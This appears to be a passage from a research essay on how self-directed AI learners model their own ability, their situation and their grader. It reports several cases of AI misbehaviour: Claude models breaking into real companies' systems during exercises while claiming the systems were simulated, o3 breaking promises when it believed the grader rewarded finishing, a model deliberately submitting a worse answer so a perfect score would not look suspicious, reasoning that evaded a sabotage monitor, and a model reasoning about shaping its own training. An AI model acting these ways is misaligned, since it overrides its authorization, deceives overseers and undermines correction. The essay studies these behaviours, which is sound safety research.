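A record describes the learner as it was at the time of recording. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems and forecasts this correctly. After training, it solves 70%, so the old forecast is now 30 points too low. The old ranking of tasks by difficulty would still be right if every task had become easier by the same amount, but practice improves performance on some tasks more than others. A learner that picks its own tasks improves most on the ones it picks, so its self-model goes out of date fastest on those tasks, where the learner relies on it most.

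Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran into a form of this problem in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*. They had an untrained agent attempt each step of a task and recorded whether it succeeded at once, succeeded after rethinking, or needed outside information. They then trained the agent on both these labels and the correct actions, so it was learning to do the steps it had been labelled as unable to do. The labels were still useful. An agent with 8 billion parameters completed 84% of household tasks while looking up information for only 15% of its actions, whereas the best method that looked something up every time completed 78%. But some of the agent's lookups may have been for steps it had since learned to do.

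Teaching a model about itself can also change the behaviour it is learning to describe. After the fine-tuning in *Strangers to Themselves*, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before the training but only 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama-3.3-70B, whose behaviour changed most, also partly described its old behaviour, but by their figures its predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with the old (0.74). Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, and it described both versions about equally well.

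The simplest remedy is to keep measuring, as MAGELLAN does, though this may be unnecessary if training changes the model only slightly. Zeng and colleagues remeasured the behaviour at intervals during training and updated the correct answers, but the results were not significantly better than with the original answers.

Guo and colleagues found that a model's reports about itself can sometimes match its changed behaviour without training on descriptions of that new behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B only on descriptions of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing that behaviour, but it still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different reports, the model described the new behaviour 79% of the time on the questions with hints, 82% on judging people's conduct and 63% on refusing requests. Without the penalty, the model described its old behaviour better than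 its new one.

The training examples apparently have to be mostly true of the model as it learns. When the researchers varied the share of examples that matched the model's current behaviour, its reports tracked that behaviour if the share was at least 70%, but became entirely unreliable at 60%. Once the model's reports tracked its behaviour, they also did so for behaviour the examples did not cover. One model also learned answers to nonsense questions, with no examples of how to report on them. Its reports of how removing a hint would affect its answer were correct 90.5% of the time on those questions and 79.8% of the time on new nonsense questions.

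This could spare a self-directed learner some of the work of measuring itself again, but it has so far worked only for reports about what a model would answer or whether it would refuse. A learner choosing what to practise needs to know whether its answers are right. The penalty that helped the reports stay current also discourages changes in behaviour, which practice is meant to produce.

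## Testing whether language models know their situation and their grader

A learner that judges its own ability well can still practise the wrong things if it misreads its surroundings or whoever marks its work. The 2022 proposal had no symbol for how others see the machine, but researchers have since tested language models' awareness of both their surroundings and their graders.

### Questions about a model's situation

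Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024. Its more than 13,000 questions, in seven categories, test what a language model knows about itself and its circumstances. Some cover facts, such as which company made the model or what it can affect in the outside world. Others require the model to pick out text it wrote, predict its own answers, or tell whether a passage comes from a test or from a conversation with a real user.

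Most questions have a fixed set of possible answers, so the score is the share the model gets right, averaged across categories. The researchers compared the models' scores with those expected from guessing and with those of people who answered as if they were the model. All 16 models beat guessing, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far behind the people on some tasks. Models trained as assistants did better than the versions without that training but were no better on general knowledge, so the dataset measures something besides how much a model knows. However, the average score combines internal awareness, such as predicting one's own answers, with external awareness, such as recognising a test.

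In 2025 Needham and colleagues focused on whether models can recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. That model is now old, and newer ones sometimes suspect they are being tested without being asked.

In all these tests, someone asks the model the question, whereas an agent in the middle of a long task has to think of the question without being prompted and then act on the answer.

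### Models told that they were in a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during security exercises in which the model was given a fictional scenario, asked to find a hidden piece of information, and told it had no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, it did have access. None of the prompts specified which systems belonged to the exercise. The incidents involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so the models had plenty of time to work out what situation they were in.

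Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to take the output as a sign of a real system. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise these signs, but it did not use them during the task. A test of separate questions would have missed this failure.

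Anthropic also restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs of a real system made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Several times during the incident, Mythos 5 had responded to such signs by noting that its next step would work whether the system was real or simulated. The step may well have worked either way, but the harm depends on whether the system is real. Suppose that finishing the exercise does 1 unit of good and breaking into a real company does 100 units of harm. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if the chance that the company is real is below 1%, so a model that is 95% sure the company is simulated should stop.

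An internal research model spent a long time checking whether it had access to the real internet, and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It later recognised its mistake and stopped at once. Its stopping was partly luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, about what people had authorised. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to proceed. Anthropic has not yet studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the same depth.

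It is hard to establish what the models believed. In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported the first three incidents. It thought then that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation, which relied on what the models said they believed. Mythos 5's later answers were inconsistent, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its replies. Its internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements were more confident than its internal state or contradicted it. The model may have held a false belief, or may have had little regard for whether the belief was true. Its case that the systems were simulated was persuasive enough that one kind of automatic monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness,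 would have missed the incident.

Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to in about 30%. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Their lower rate is encouraging, but the experiment cannot show whether they would recognize a real system.

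### Whose preferences a model follows

Knowledge of the grader is harder to test, because a model that aims at a high score and one that aims to do the job properly behave alike whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as a model's tendency to act on what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which is earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each combination of the two.

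| | Acts as the designers intended | Earns reward in an unintended way |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reason about reward | Simply solves a coding task | A game-playing program steers its boat in circles to collect points |
| Reasons about reward | Leaves the tests alone because the grader would probably catch any cheating | Cheats on the tests because this would raise the score |

To separate the two aims, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models that the grader and other people wanted opposite things. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one run of reinforcement learning (training on rewards) that included no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the longer paper on this work, describes the procedure.

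1. The researchers describe an imaginary world in which, for example, the grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks, while users prefer single ones. A language model expands each side's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
2. One copy of the model trains on these documents. A second copy trains on documents in which the two sides have swapped preferences.
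3. Both copies do the same coding tasks.
4. The researchers count how often each copy uses double quotation marks and calculate

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them

If the first copy uses them in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that follows the users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both sides has a gap near zero.

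Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognize this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, and GPT-5.5 also treated such a conflict as a test. The documents have to give both sides' preferences because models otherwise guess the missing one. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that an invented EU law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must want that style too.

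The researchers used three coding style choices with no right answer and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3, whether the other side was the users, OpenAI's leadership or the invented law. When neither side was the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. The training had therefore made the model more responsive to its grader in particular.

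The researchers also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 runs of each kind.

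| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was less honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, but more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its rate of 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

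The method passed two checks. The researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the side it had learned to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, had a mean gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

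It is less clear how general the result is. The gap grew by different amounts on different sets of tasks, and on some of them the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a course project that tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on rewards. The project did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had much less of this training than o3, but the failed replication is a reason not to expect reward-seeking in every model.

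These experiments test whether a model uses its beliefs about the grader, but not whether such beliefs are normally accurate, because the researchers made them up. Højmark and colleagues collect some separate evidence on accuracy. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the versions of o3 looked for the grading program or read it in up to a third of runs. Anthropic documented a case in which a Claude model with unauthorised access to the correct answers submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between training tasks that were easier and harder to exploit. Suppressing the activity that represented the grader lowered the model's reward, so the model's information about the grader was accurate enough to help it score.

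### What kind of training favours reward-seeking

Training on rewards need not produce reward-seeking, because a model could learn a separate good habit for every task. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to work out when reasoning about reward would win. On each attempt, the learner either reasons about reward or relies on a skill specific to the task, and training shifts it towards whichever succeeds more often. In its simplest form, the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward changes in proportion to

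share × (1 − share) × (success rate with such reasoning − success rate without it)

Suppose 1% of attempts involve such reasoning and 60% of those succeed, compared with 50% of the rest. The product is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.001, so the share grows very slowly at first. If the specific skill improves quickly enough to catch up, the growth stops.

Training on varied tasks can favor reasoning about graders over narrower tricks, because what a learner works out about graders on one task may help on many others, while a trick for one kind of puzzle may not. Suppose there are 101 kinds of task, and practice at reasoning about reward on any one of them brings 5% of its benefit to each of the others. Such reasoning then improves 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6 times as fast as it would with one kind of task. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to become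 dominant.

The author warns that several assumptions are unrealistic, including that skill gained with one approach never helps the other. A commenter adds that arithmetic skill also transfers well between tasks, though it isn't reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour general strategies of every kind, including real competence.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the measurements are meant to give researchers a shared way to test them.

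A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself, if it happens to occur in answers that score well for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If the trait score of each answer stays fixed,

change in the trait's average level = covariance of (growth factor of each answer, trait score of each answer)

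An answer's growth factor is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, and only one mentions the grader. If training raises that answer's probability to 0.6, the growth factors are 1.2 and 0.8. The covariance between growth factor and mentioning the grader is then 0.1, which equals the rise in probability. The covariance is the same whether mentioning the grader helped or was incidental.

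If varied training does favour reward-seeking, that is a problem for systems that invent their own practice tasks, because they need variety to keep improving. R-Zero, for example, did worse without its penalty for repetition. It also grades every task by majority vote, so anything its solver learned about how to score well with that grader would apply to every new question.

### Learning the subject or learning the marking

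A learner that selects its own tasks has good reasons to model its grader, because it can then work out which mistakes matter and avoid questions nobody can mark. Lang and Baum's digit reader could not avoid such questions. If the grader measures the right thing accurately, whatever raises the score is also worth learning, and a better model of the grader helps the learner find it sooner. Even a learner that cares only about reward may then behave well. *Physics of RL* allows for a reward-seeker that works out what a good grader would reward and does that. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

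The counterargument is that graders make mistakes, and a learner that chooses its own tasks can choose those where the grader is wrong. Suppose it can practise two kinds of problem, and the grader accepts a certain type of wrong answer on the second kind.

| Problems | Competence before and after practice | Score before and after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
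| Marked wrongly | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.90 |

A learner that follows progress, as MAGELLAN does, but measures it by the score would see progress of 0.10 on the first kind of problem and 0.40 on the second. If it chose in proportion to progress, it would spend 80% of its time on the second kind, which teaches it nothing. A fixed curriculum would at least limit how often such problems came up. Giving the learner a more accurate model of the grader makes its choices worse, because it can then find the badly marked problems before trying them. CompassPlay's proposer did something similar by trial and error when it began to copy theorems.

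Højmark and colleagues add that reward-seeking may be hard to detect and remove. A reward-seeker can do well on the tests meant to expose it, and training against its misbehaviour may only change its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The risk is greater if the learner also sets the measure of success. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model rate its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the rating as the reward. The 60 runs produced very different models. Some claimed to have feelings, some produced strings of hyphenated words, and one wrote that its draft was complete and deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, but the 2022 scheme would face the same problem if it could choose its own measure of success. When the learner and the grader are the same network, even a perfect model of the grader provides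 no independent information about whether an answer is good.

A model might also use information about its training to influence how training changes it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, that training could reinforce its current behavior. A self-directed learner needs some of this foresight to choose what to practice. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to regard the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended, but the same reasoning could protect goals the developers would want to change.

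Which of the two arguments applies depends mostly on how often the grader is wrong and whether the learner can steer towards those cases. A wrong answer can easily pass a majority vote but is unlikely to pass when the grader runs a program on many hidden inputs. People can also keep a second measure that the learner neither trains on nor chooses, and look for tasks where the grader's score rises but the second measure does not. The method with opposing documents could also show whether a learner picks different practice tasks when its beliefs about the grader change. So far, Højmark and colleagues have used it only on tasks that people had chosen.
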